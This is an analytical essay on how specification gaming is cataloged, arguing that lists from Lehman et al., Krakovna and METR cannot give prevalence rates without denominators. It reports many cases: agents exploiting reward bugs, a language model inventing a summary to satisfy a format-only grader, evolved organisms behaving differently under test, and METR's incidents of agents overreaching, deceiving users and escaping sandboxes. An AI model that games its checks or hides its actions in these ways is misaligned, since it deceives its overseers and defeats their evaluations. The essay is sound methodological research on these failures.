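# Specification gaming: lists of examples, measured rates and the missing denominator

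## What specification gaming is, and what a rate of it would need

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective of an AI system without achieving what the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework in *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind. The mark is meant to encourage learning, but the student gets a good mark without learning the material.

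A computer can only optimize something it can compute, so the designer has to settle for writing the objective as a formula. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) uses the example of a robot that should carry a mug from one place to another without breaking anything. That wish is the ideal specification. The design specification is the formula that goes into the system, perhaps with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. Specification gaming requires a good score for behaviour the designer did not want, so a robot that drops the mug and scores badly has failed but has not gamed its specification.

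Most researchers who work on reinforcement learning and language models call specification gaming "reward hacking", though they don't always give the term the same scope. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers reserve the term for exploits that arise during training, while others extend it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training has ended. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists five synonyms and closely related terms, including specification gaming. Two counts of "reward hacking" may therefore cover different behaviours.

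### Three ways of searching for a high score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how evolutionary computation works. A program stores a population of candidate solutions as data, copies them with random changes, scores every candidate with a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. For a legged robot, the fitness function might be the distance it covers before it falls, and nothing in the process checks how it covers that distance. Some experiments in the field have no fitness function. Digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and whatever copies itself persists. Anyone counting gaming in evolutionary computation has to decide whether to include those experiments, since they have no explicit objective to satisfy.

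Reinforcement learning usually trains one agent rather than a population. The agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine how it acts, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Over many attempts, its behaviour shifts toward whatever the reward function scores highly. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as part of the specification, along with the reward function, so a bug in a physics simulator can also be a loophole for the agent to exploit.

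The best-known case is described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

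Krakovna and colleagues attribute the result to a fault in reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal because it reaches the goal too rarely to learn from it. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward equals the change in some measure of position, so a loop back to the starting point adds no net reward, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave a reward on every lap.

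Wang and colleagues use R(x, y) for the value of an output y in situation x under the true objective, and r(x, y) for the proxy, the score that training uses. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability toward outputs that raise r and degrade R. For the boat, r is the points and R is something like how well it races. They also report a strict definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which optimizing the proxy has to lower the expected true reward. An agent whose score climbs while its real performance stays flat would count as gaming under the DeepMind wording but not under the strict definition. Nobody observes R directly, so counting cases requires a substitute for it, such as a person who watches the boat.

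A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and edits code over many steps to complete a task. The search for a high score can happen both in training and in use. During training, developers often use reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker, such as unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one. In use, the agent can run tests itself, read the failures and try again, with no change to its parameters. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a small version of this second search. They give a model three attempts at a programming problem and, after each attempt, show it what every test expected and what its code produced. One test expects a wrong answer. In the default setting, the model may quit without submitting code. If it submits code that passes every test, including the wrong one, the researchers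 count the run as gaming.

These kinds of optimizer overlap. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs against an evaluation function and uses language models to propose the mutations, so a case of gaming in it could go under evolutionary computation or under language models.

### The recurrence claim

Many writers hold that specification gaming appears repeatedly under different kinds of optimizer (the recurrence claim). Krakovna and colleagues call the behaviours "common" and mention around 60 collected examples. Rudner and Toner write that researchers have observed gaming repeatedly, and cite the boat and a tic-tac-toe player that evolved to win by crashing its opponents' software. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the diversity and abundance of their anecdotes that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". Surprise is broader than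 gaming because it includes solutions that were better than anyone hoped for, but Lehman and colleagues think its most common form is probably a mismatch between what researchers select for and what they meant to select for. They suggest that future work could study the prevalence of surprise directly, for example by surveying practitioners.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) call reward hacking common in many reinforcement-learning and evolutionary systems and a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve. They were in a good position to count hacks, because they logged the configurations, evaluation functions and resulting programs from more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments that 11 mathematicians created over three months. But what they report about reward hacking comes from interviews and messages. One user, for instance, found that the system had invented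 a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". They do not report how many of the experiments contained a hack.

Wang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds, without relying on cases, that reward hacking is inevitable. Human aims have many dimensions, and any practical evaluator reduces them to a single score. Very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can then earn the same score, and strong optimization pushes a system toward whichever is easiest to produce. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate language models, disputes that reward hacking is inevitable. It argues that stronger optimization may expose a flaw in the proxy score but can also improve what the proxy stands for, and that which of these happens has to be measured. This objection seems right. Even if Wang and colleagues' argument holds in full, it gives no frequency,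 since it is consistent with gaming in one run out of ten or one run out of a million.

The recurrence claim usually combines four claims: that gaming exists under a given optimizer, that it is common there, that it is more common under one optimizer than under another, and that it is increasing. People easily move from one to another, but the four need very different evidence.

One verified case is enough to show that specification gaming exists, however many other runs are free of it. Verifying a case means showing what the designer intended, what the score rewarded, and that the score rose without the intended result. The boat is such a case for reinforcement learning. For evolutionary computation, Lehman and colleagues report that Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s and scored them on average speed over the ground, got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. For language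 models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues show a transcript in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was asked to summarize an article whose file was empty. The model read the scoring script, which checked only the format, and made up a summary.

Reported cases show that specification gaming happens, but readers also need to know the number of runs to tell how common it is. Suppose a team reports 30 cases. That is 30% of runs if the team ran its system 100 times, but 0.003% if it ran the system a million times.

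Comparing optimizers requires a rate for each, measured in the same way. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made this kind of comparison between versions of language models. They tested four pairs of openly available models in the same eight settings. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, partly with reinforcement learning. The later model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. These figures don't give the rates themselves, since a 170% rise could be from 1% to 2.7% or from 30% to 81%. The researchers also note that the earlier models had more trouble making progress in some of the complicated settings, which made gaming impossible there. Differences in ability may therefore explain part of the increase.

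Showing that gaming is increasing requires rates from at least two dates, again measured in the same way. If the team with 30 cases in a million runs finds 60 cases in ten million runs the next year, its rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, even though its collection has doubled.

### What goes into a rate

All three of these claims need a prevalence, which is the number of cases (the numerator) divided by the number of units in which a case could have occurred (the denominator), for a stated population of units. The term comes from the study of disease. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter, gives the rule that everyone in the numerator is also in the denominator, so a prevalence always lies between zero and one. A catalog, meaning a published list of cases without a record of the runs that produced none, has no denominator.

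Counting cases of specification gaming requires a definition of a case. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require that the developers or users did not intend the action and that it scores highly on the evaluation function. The second condition is easy to check, but the first depends on someone's account of what they wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unwelcome exploits and welcome novelties lie on a spectrum and that they have no objective way to tell them apart. At the welcome end they place Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which surprised human experts and helped the program win. They also allow that finding a loophole, as the boat did, is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximize a score.

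The numerator is then the number of cases that meet the definition, each counted once. Krakovna and colleagues, Rudner and Toner, and Anthropic all describe the boat race, but it counts as one case. *EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling four kinds of case into one rate: exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Sometimes there are no individual cases to count. In one of the settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model plays a customer-service agent and has to send each customer a link for rating it. A single missing link might be an oversight, so the measure of gaming is how much more often the model leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones.

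A rate for the study of the 11 mathematicians could use programs, experiments, mathematical problems or mathematicians as its denominator. AlphaEvolve can generate tens of thousands of programs in one experiment, so a single hack would look negligible per program but considerable per mathematician. The experiments were also not independent of each other, because users often stopped one, changed the setup and started again.

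A rate also has to account for opportunity, meaning whether a task contains an exploit that the system could find and use. HealthKnowledge, a teaching site for public health, gives a parallel rule for disease, which is that the denominator should include everyone at risk. Dividing by all runs gives how often gaming happens in practice, while dividing by only the runs with a loophole gives how often a system exploits one when it can. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built an opportunity into every setting, so their rates are of the second kind. They cannot serve as the base rate, which is the prevalence in the whole population of interest before anyone picks cases out of it. Converting one to the other requires the share of ordinary tasks that contain a loophole. If the team with 30 cases in 100 runs had planted a loophole in every task, and one ordinary task in a thousand contains a similar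 one, the base rate would be about 0.03%, assuming that the system behaves the same way in both kinds of task and finds no other loopholes.

Every count also depends on the detector used to find cases, which may be a human reader, a test the agent never saw, a check for altered files, or another model acting as judge. Detectors miss some cases and flag some runs with no gaming. The score itself is a poor detector because a gamed run looks like a success. One of the mathematicians told Bäuerle and colleagues that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Watching the game was enough to detect the boat's gaming. A thousand-line program takes much longer to check, and a busy team may check only the results that look too good.

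*EvalSafetyGap* calls for most of this in any report of reward hacking: the unit of analysis, the opportunity to inspect tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging a case, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole. The review also notes that red teaming, in which testers look for failures in any way they can think of, is good at finding failures, but that the number found is not an estimate of prevalence, because testers change what they try as they learn what works. Estimating prevalence would also require a model of how their attempts sample the wider population.

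## How the lists of examples were compiled

Much of the evidence for the recurrence claim comes from three catalogs. Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from researchers in evolutionary computation. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and first author of the DeepMind article on specification gaming, keeps a public list that covers every kind of optimizer. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, charts incidents involving AI agents. The compilers drew on different people and had different ideas of what to include, so their totals measure different things.

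### A call for anecdotes

Researchers in digital evolution had long told each other stories about experiments that went wrong in amusing ways, but they rarely published them. To collect these stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call to the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. The organizers chose 32 anecdotes about the work of more than 50 researchers. If each submission contained one anecdote, they chose a little over a third. They call the collection "greatest hits", and everyone who contributed a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper.

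Co-authorship probably helped accuracy, since the people who had run the experiments told the stories under their own names. It also gave them a reason to send in their best story, while researchers whose fitness functions had worked as intended had nothing to submit.

Not all of the 32 anecdotes are about specification gaming. The organizers sorted them into four groups, two of which are clearly gaming. In "misspecified fitness functions", evolution maximized the score in a way the experimenter had not meant to reward, and in "unintended debugging" it exploited a bug in software or hardware. The other two groups contain valid solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected and solutions that resemble something in nature. One of the valid solutions came from a team looking for fast gaits for a six-legged robot, who ran a separate search for every combination of how long each foot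 touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could exist if no foot ever touched the ground, but evolution found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The two gaming groups contain 11 titled stories. Several describe more than one exploit, so there are about 20 exploits.

The first of the 11 is about the falling creatures of Karl Sims, a co-author of the paper. In this 1994 work, each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that controlled the forces at its joints, and the body and network evolved together. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. But a creature lived for only ten simulated seconds, and a tall one could score well in that time by falling over, which converted its initial height into speed. Some somersaulted to travel further. Sims prevented this by giving each creature time to settle and lose the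 energy of its initial stance before scoring began.

Peter Krcah, who later built on this work with different simulation software, had similar trouble when he tried to evolve jumping. He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

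### Krakovna's list

Krakovna introduced her list in April 2018 in a post called *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She gathered examples into one spreadsheet, drawing on lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and on the paper by Lehman and colleagues. Anyone can propose an example through an online form, and some have done so anonymously.

Krakovna decides which examples to include based on whether they fit the definition of specification gaming, which excludes behaviour that is merely surprising. She admits that the category is "somewhat vague", but says she means behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". She also shortens or clarifies some of the descriptions. In the version of the post on her own website, she thanks Peter Vamplew for helping to make the descriptions more structured. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*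 holds a copy of that version.

The list started with 30 examples. By about the end of 2019, people had sent in 20 more through the form, and Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60 in April 2020. Krakovna puts it at over 70 in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, recent attention had brought in new submissions.

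When the list had about 50 examples, Krakovna estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it. That is about twelve minutes per example, enough to check a description against the definition but not to investigate what happened in the experiment. She relied on the people who had found and summarized the cases, and their sources vary a lot in quality. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet with entries up to 2021, contains 62 cases. Most come from research papers, but others come from YouTube videos, a software bug report, a comment on the forum Hacker News and a tweet. The tweet is by someone who connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, rewarding it for speed and discouraging it from hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because there are no bumpers on the back.

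That story is plausible, and it is clearly specification gaming if it happened. Some other entries may not be specification gaming. An agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear, supposedly through a flaw in the software, but according to a note in the entry, this may be an intended feature of the game. In another entry, computer-controlled opponents in the video game *Elite Dangerous* acquired absurdly powerful weapons. The entry attributes this to a networking fault that let them merge the properties of different weapons. It is not clear that anything was optimizing a score.

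### The list sorted by optimizer and year

A later copy of Krakovna's list contains 69 examples, with entries up to 2023, and gives the type of system for almost all of them. It circulates under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, although that is the name of a related problem. The table below sorts the examples by type of system and year of the original source.

| Type of system | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2015 | 2016–2019 | 2020–2023 | Total |
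|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary computation | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 2 | 29 |
| Language models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Other or unknown | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 9 | 35 | 9 | 69 |

The first row combines the labels for genetic algorithms, evolutionary algorithms, evolved creatures and evolved organisms. The second includes five cases of reward modelling, where the agent's reward comes from a model trained on human feedback. The last group contains three cases from PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games, two from image generators, one from a program that searches for molecules, and the *Elite Dangerous* weapons. Where the later copy has only the year of a retelling, as with an experiment on landing aircraft, the table gives the year of the original work, taken from the earlier copy.

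Some of the category assignments are debatable. Two of the cases classed as evolutionary concern Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that was meant to discover useful rules of thumb, and these could reasonably go under "other". The years are years of publication, so they only roughly indicate when the behavior occurred. The tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents' software competed in 1997 but appears under 2018, when Lehman and colleagues published the story.

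Of the 29 reinforcement-learning cases in this table, 24 come from 2016 to 2019. Krakovna launched the list in 2018, and contributors are likely to send in cases they have just come across, so this clustering doesn't mean that agents seldom gamed their rewards before then or mostly stopped afterwards. The 26 evolutionary cases are spread much more evenly, from 1983 to 2019. Half of them reached the list through the paper by Lehman and colleagues, whose call for anecdotes went to both newcomers and people who had been in the field for years. Nobody made a similar call to reinforcement-learning researchers for this list. If someone had, the totals for the two kinds of optimizer could be quite different.

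The later copy has nine cases that the earlier one lacks. Six of them involve language models, and none involves evolutionary algorithms. Two older cases are missing, the Roomba and the neural networks that evolved to exploit the order in which food and poison appeared. It is unclear whether Krakovna removed them or the copyist lost them, but either way, a larger total does not mean that every earlier case was kept.

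The language-model cases are also harder to judge. Krakovna told AI Impacts that deciding whether such a case is specification gaming or a failure of capability requires a judgement call. One clear case is a model that produced gibberish when its developers trained it only to maximize ROUGE, an automatic score for summaries. The model raised the score, which was its objective, without writing a good summary. The entry for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which repeatedly tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future, is less clear. It lists "output the most likely next word" as the misspecified goal, but nothing in it indicates that the chatbot did well on that goal by insisting on the wrong date, so the chatbot may simply have made a mistake. The entry for Galactica, a language model from Meta that made up scientific papers, has the same weakness. A stricter curator could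 leave out several of the newer entries and still keep all the older ones.

### The same case in several lists

Krakovna built her list from other people's lists, so adding the catalogs together would count some cases twice. She credits 12 of the 62 entries in the earlier copy to Lehman and colleagues, and gives their paper as the original source for two more. Lehman and colleagues also tell three stories that she credits to other people, so at least 17 of her entries also appear among their 32 anecdotes.

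The credits can't be used to remove the duplicates, because they record how a case reached Krakovna, not where else it had appeared. Six of the 12 entries credited to Lehman and colleagues also credit someone else. Sims's falling creatures, for example, are credited to both the paper and the blogger Janelle Shane. Someone merging the lists would have to match cases by their original experiments.

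Some of the paper's exploits are missing from the list, even though Krakovna intended it to be comprehensive. Neither copy includes Krcah's motionless towers, an optical design with a lens more than 20 metres thick, or a map of underground rock that scored very well on a standard geological measure but that an expert dismissed as impossible to take seriously.

In at least one case, the compilers disagree about whether gaming took place. Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure a chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did this perfectly, but the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and its performance fell when Thompson disabled parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, whereas Krakovna counts it as specification gaming.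 Which classification is right depends on what Thompson wanted. The circuit met his aim if he wanted any circuit that could separate the signals, but not if he wanted a connected digital circuit, as the entry in *Goal Misgeneralisation* describes it.

What counts as one entry varies even within Krakovna's list. Sims's 1994 work has three entries, one for the falling creatures and two for creatures that exploited bugs in the physics simulator. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment has one entry, which describes four different exploits. Some agents "surfed" on boxes by moving while standing on top, and others launched themselves into the air by running up ramps at the right angle. If each exploit had its own entry, the list would have three more reinforcement learning cases.

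An example can also be assigned to the wrong kind of optimizer. A team at the University of Freiburg found two exploits in the Atari game Q\*bert with agents trained using evolution strategies, a decades-old evolutionary method, so Lehman and colleagues include both in their collection. A reader who hears of these exploits is likely to classify them as reinforcement learning, because Atari games are a common benchmark in that field.

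In one exploit, the agent stays on the first level and lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The agent gets points for killing the enemy and repeats the trick until the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, it can do this because the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. In Krakovna's entry, the kill instead earns enough points for an extra life. Both accounts describe an endless source of points, but the mechanism matters for deciding whether this was a bug or an unwise scoring rule.

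The other exploit was unknown before the agent found it. The agent completes the first level with a particular sequence of actions, and for unknown reasons the game doesn't advance to the second. The platforms start to blink, and the agent moves around, apparently aimlessly, while its score climbs. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolls over many times. The best published score for the game had been around 24,000, and this agent reached nearly a million. The original developers of Q\*bert, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug either.

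The later copy of Krakovna's list labels both exploits as evolutionary. Classifying them by game instead would change the totals from 26 evolutionary and 29 reinforcement-learning cases to 24 and 31. The shift is small, but it comes from a single experiment and would turn a near balance into a clear lead for reinforcement learning.

Other cases look like duplicates but are separate results. In 2018 David Ha used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could modify its own body. It developed extremely long legs and reached its goal by falling forward. Sims's creatures had done much the same in 1994, but in a different simulator and under a different optimizer. A pair like this is much better evidence that specification gaming recurs than another retelling of the boat race.

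### METR's incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* charts 44 cases in which an AI agent acted clearly against the user's intention. METR collected them for a report on the risks from advanced AI in February and March 2026, and adds new ones as it finds them. Unlike Krakovna, it did not rely on public submissions.

Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own capability evaluations of models that companies had shared with it. Another 24 come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards, which report tests of a model at its release, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies taking part in the assessment supplied the last two anonymously. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same three kinds of source and says that METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

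METR chose cases from its own evaluations differently from those in public documents. In the evaluations, it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept those that seemed most interesting in what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". If each incident corresponds to one solution, the chart omits more than four fifths of the known cheating. METR also thinks there were probably more attempts that failed. For the public documents, it had an AI agent search for incidents, then included every individual incident that the developer had described in enough detail. It left out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and believes most of the public incidents happened in real use.

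Krakovna's entries come from many contributors, but nearly half of METR's incidents come from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. This can't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than others, because a company that describes its incidents in detail will get more of them onto the chart than one that publishes a summary or nothing.

The chart also covers overreach and deception rather than specification gaming. METR scores each incident for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed (overreach) and for what it did to hide its actions (deception). An agent that breaks out of its sandbox, the restricted environment it is supposed to work in, has overreached whether or not this improves its score on the task. An agent that satisfies a badly written test without realizing anything is wrong has gamed the specification but would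 not belong on the chart. The 18 incidents from METR's evaluations are the closest match, since METR selected them from solutions it had judged to be cheating. Adding all 44 incidents to Krakovna's list would mix two definitions.

METR had a model, Claude Opus 4.7, grade the severity of each incident within broad tiers. Seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card, which is a reason for caution about the exact scores but doesn't affect the number of incidents on the chart. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from the logs, so METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up in a system card or in METR's files,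 and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

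## Which cases get noticed, told and repeated

An instance of specification gaming reaches a catalog only if someone notices something odd, works out that the system is gaming its objective, and writes it down or tells somebody. Someone then has to submit it, and a compiler has to choose it. Cases drop out at every step, so the catalogs are too short. They also aren't a random sample, because cases that are easy to spot and fun to tell are more likely to get through each step. Repetition can also inflate the apparent number of cases. One of the most popular cautionary tales about neural networks probably never happened, though textbooks, lectures and newspapers have repeated it for decades.

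### Noticing a case and understanding it

A gamed run looks like a success, so an experimenter needs some reason to doubt it. In several of the stories that Lehman and colleagues collected, the reason was a score that seemed too good. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. The evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

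A similar warning sign appeared in one set of experiments with GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving its code. A candidate program scored well if its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, although their code was obviously still broken. One candidate had deleted the text files, which caused the scoring program to give full marks to that candidate and all the others.

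Both exploits were noticed because they worked too well. An exploit that adds a few percent to a score is easier to miss, so relying on people to notice exploits lowers the count and leaves the more extreme cases.

Charles Ofria noticed an exploit because it spoiled his experiment. He was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates in the main population stayed flat at first, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating during the test. The test results alone would not have revealed the problem.

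Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011, since expanded), quotes a case from reinforcement learning that was even easier to miss, because a researcher who recorded only the score would have counted it as a success. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that played Atari pinball better than humans. They made heat maps of the pixels that influenced its decisions and found that, after long training, it focused on a few high-scoring switches and no longer tracked the flippers. The network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would probably have ended the player's turn for tilting it.

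Even someone who notices an odd result may not think it worth pursuing. In one case, which didn't involve gaming, a master's student named Frenoy found that some digital organisms kept genes for cooperation that put them at a disadvantage. These genes overlapped with essential genes, so mutations could rarely remove them without damaging those too. Frenoy had never heard of overlapping genes and took the result for an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting told him that such genes exist in nature.

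### Why researchers in digital evolution kept quiet

Most of the surprises that researchers in digital evolution noticed never reached a journal, and Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Because surprise is subjective, many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The surprising behaviour was often irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of answering it. Papers also conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often penalise authors who don't follow this convention. These reasons are consistent with the stories, but they are the judgements of experienced researchers, not survey results.

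William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. Evolution achieved a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The searches had exposed two flaws in the model, but a project that ends this way is unlikely to produce a paper about them.

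In other cases the developers fixed the problem and carried on. While a team was developing NERO, a video game in which robots evolve as people play, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls. The team removed the cause, a little-known bug in the game engine. In the version released in 2005 the robots walk around walls, so nobody could learn of the exploit from the finished game.

This underreporting lowers the count, and it affects some cases more than others. Researchers passed on the amusing stories within their research groups and used them as comic relief in talks. A fitness function that only produced a useless design left them with no story to tell. Lehman and colleagues think even some of the good stories have probably been forgotten as researchers retired.

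The call for anecdotes reversed these incentives. The organizers asked for surprises, so subjectivity was no longer an objection. Failures that had been distractions from the original research question were now the subject of the paper, and the organizers wanted the early attempts that authors usually leave out. Researchers could now become co-authors by describing a failure, which would previously have taken up space in their own papers.

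The idea grew out of a suggestion that Elizabeth Ostrowski had made over a decade earlier, and the organizers copied the offer of co-authorship from Tim Taylor, who had used it for another paper. Their offer brought in 90 submissions. This is good evidence that researchers had kept quiet because of the incentives rather than because they had no cases, though it cannot show how many cases are still untold.

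Researchers in digital evolution often tell such stories to persuade biologists and other sceptics that simulated evolution can be creative. Lehman and colleagues shared that aim, and also wanted to replace hearsay with accounts from the original scientists. People who choose stories to persuade sceptics have a reason to prefer an ingenious exploit to a clumsy one.

### Repaired rewards in reinforcement learning

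In reinforcement learning, much of the evidence of unreported failures comes from brief remarks. Branwen quotes a 2017 paper in which Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack bricks, with extra rewards for steps such as reaching and grasping. They warn that designers must be very careful with such rewards, and mention "several unexpected failure cases" from their own work. In one, the agent held on to its brick because stacking it meant losing the reward for grasping before it got the reward for stacking. In another, it flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point. Remarks like this show that failures occurred, but not how often.

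Sometimes a paper describes only the fix, not the failures that prompted it. Simulated walkers often learn odd gaits such as hopping. According to Branwen, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) added a penalty for impacts to try to prevent this, and Heess and colleagues (2017) gave their walkers random shoves so that they would learn gaits that also work in other settings. Readers who see only the finished method have to guess how many bad gaits came before it.

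Other cases circulate only by word of mouth. Alex Irpan, one of the people whose lists Krakovna drew on, retells three stories from other researchers. A coworker's agent was supposed to navigate a room, but it learned to walk out of bounds immediately, which ended the attempt with zero reward. Staying would probably have earned it a negative reward. A friend defined a robot arm's target relative to a table that wasn't fixed in place, so the arm slammed into the table until the table fell over and brought the target to the arm. The third researcher rewarded a robot hand for how far it drove in a nail, and it punched the nail in without using the hammer. When the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

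Irpan admits that all three stories are secondhand and that he hasn't seen any videos. He finds them plausible because he has had similar trouble himself. They do sound plausible, but he doesn't name the researchers, so readers can't check the stories or find out how many duller failures the same people had.

Researchers seem more willing to publish a failure when it makes their agent look clever. Le Paine and colleagues (2019) trained an agent called R2D3 partly on human demonstrations. One task was to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. The agent instead learned to press the block against the sensor in a precise way that triggered a bug, which kept the sensor active after the block had moved away. The researchers fixed the bug and checked that the agent could learn to stack properly. But they also presented the exploit as evidence that their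 agents had a desirable ability to discover strategies unknown to the human demonstrators. Similarly, OpenAI's hide-and-seek researchers described box surfing as one of two new strategies that emerged late in training.

A failure is also more likely to be retold if it is funny or shocking. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were training a language model on human ratings when someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The training ran while the developers slept, and by morning the model was producing coherent obscenities. If it had produced gibberish, they would probably have fixed the sign and never mentioned it.

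The boat race has all of these advantages. The agent beat human players, the video is funny without explanation, and Clark and Amodei's post was about faulty reward functions, so the failure was its main subject. An agent that learns to stand still because moving is risky may be just as good an example of gaming, but few people would watch a video of it.

In reinforcement learning too, the lists leave out cases that people fixed without reporting. They also make the typical case look more ingenious than it is, because people prefer clever or funny failures.

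### Why the striking cases spread

Krakovna was surprised by how widely people used her list. When it had about 50 examples, she said it was popular partly because it is fun to read about AI systems cheating in unexpected ways, and noted that many people had posted their favourites on Twitter. She also credited the standard format and the form that lets anyone contribute. She concluded that material explaining AI safety to outsiders is more likely to have an impact if it is fun.

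She also found the list useful in arguments. People who hear a single example tend to reply that the designer could just close that loophole, but fifty examples make it easier to see that closing loopholes one at a time doesn't scale.

Readers who reviewed the list gave similar reasons for liking it. One found the examples great fun but thought it obvious that systems would behave this way. Another used to make up examples in conversation, and was confident they were representative but not sure that anything like them had happened. The list solved that problem by providing cases with sources, but it didn't show that the cases were representative. A dull example would have been less useful to either reader.

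Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, argue that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they call the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember, but other factors also make examples easy to remember, and these distort the estimate.

In one of their experiments, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. Listeners who wrote down the names they remembered recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

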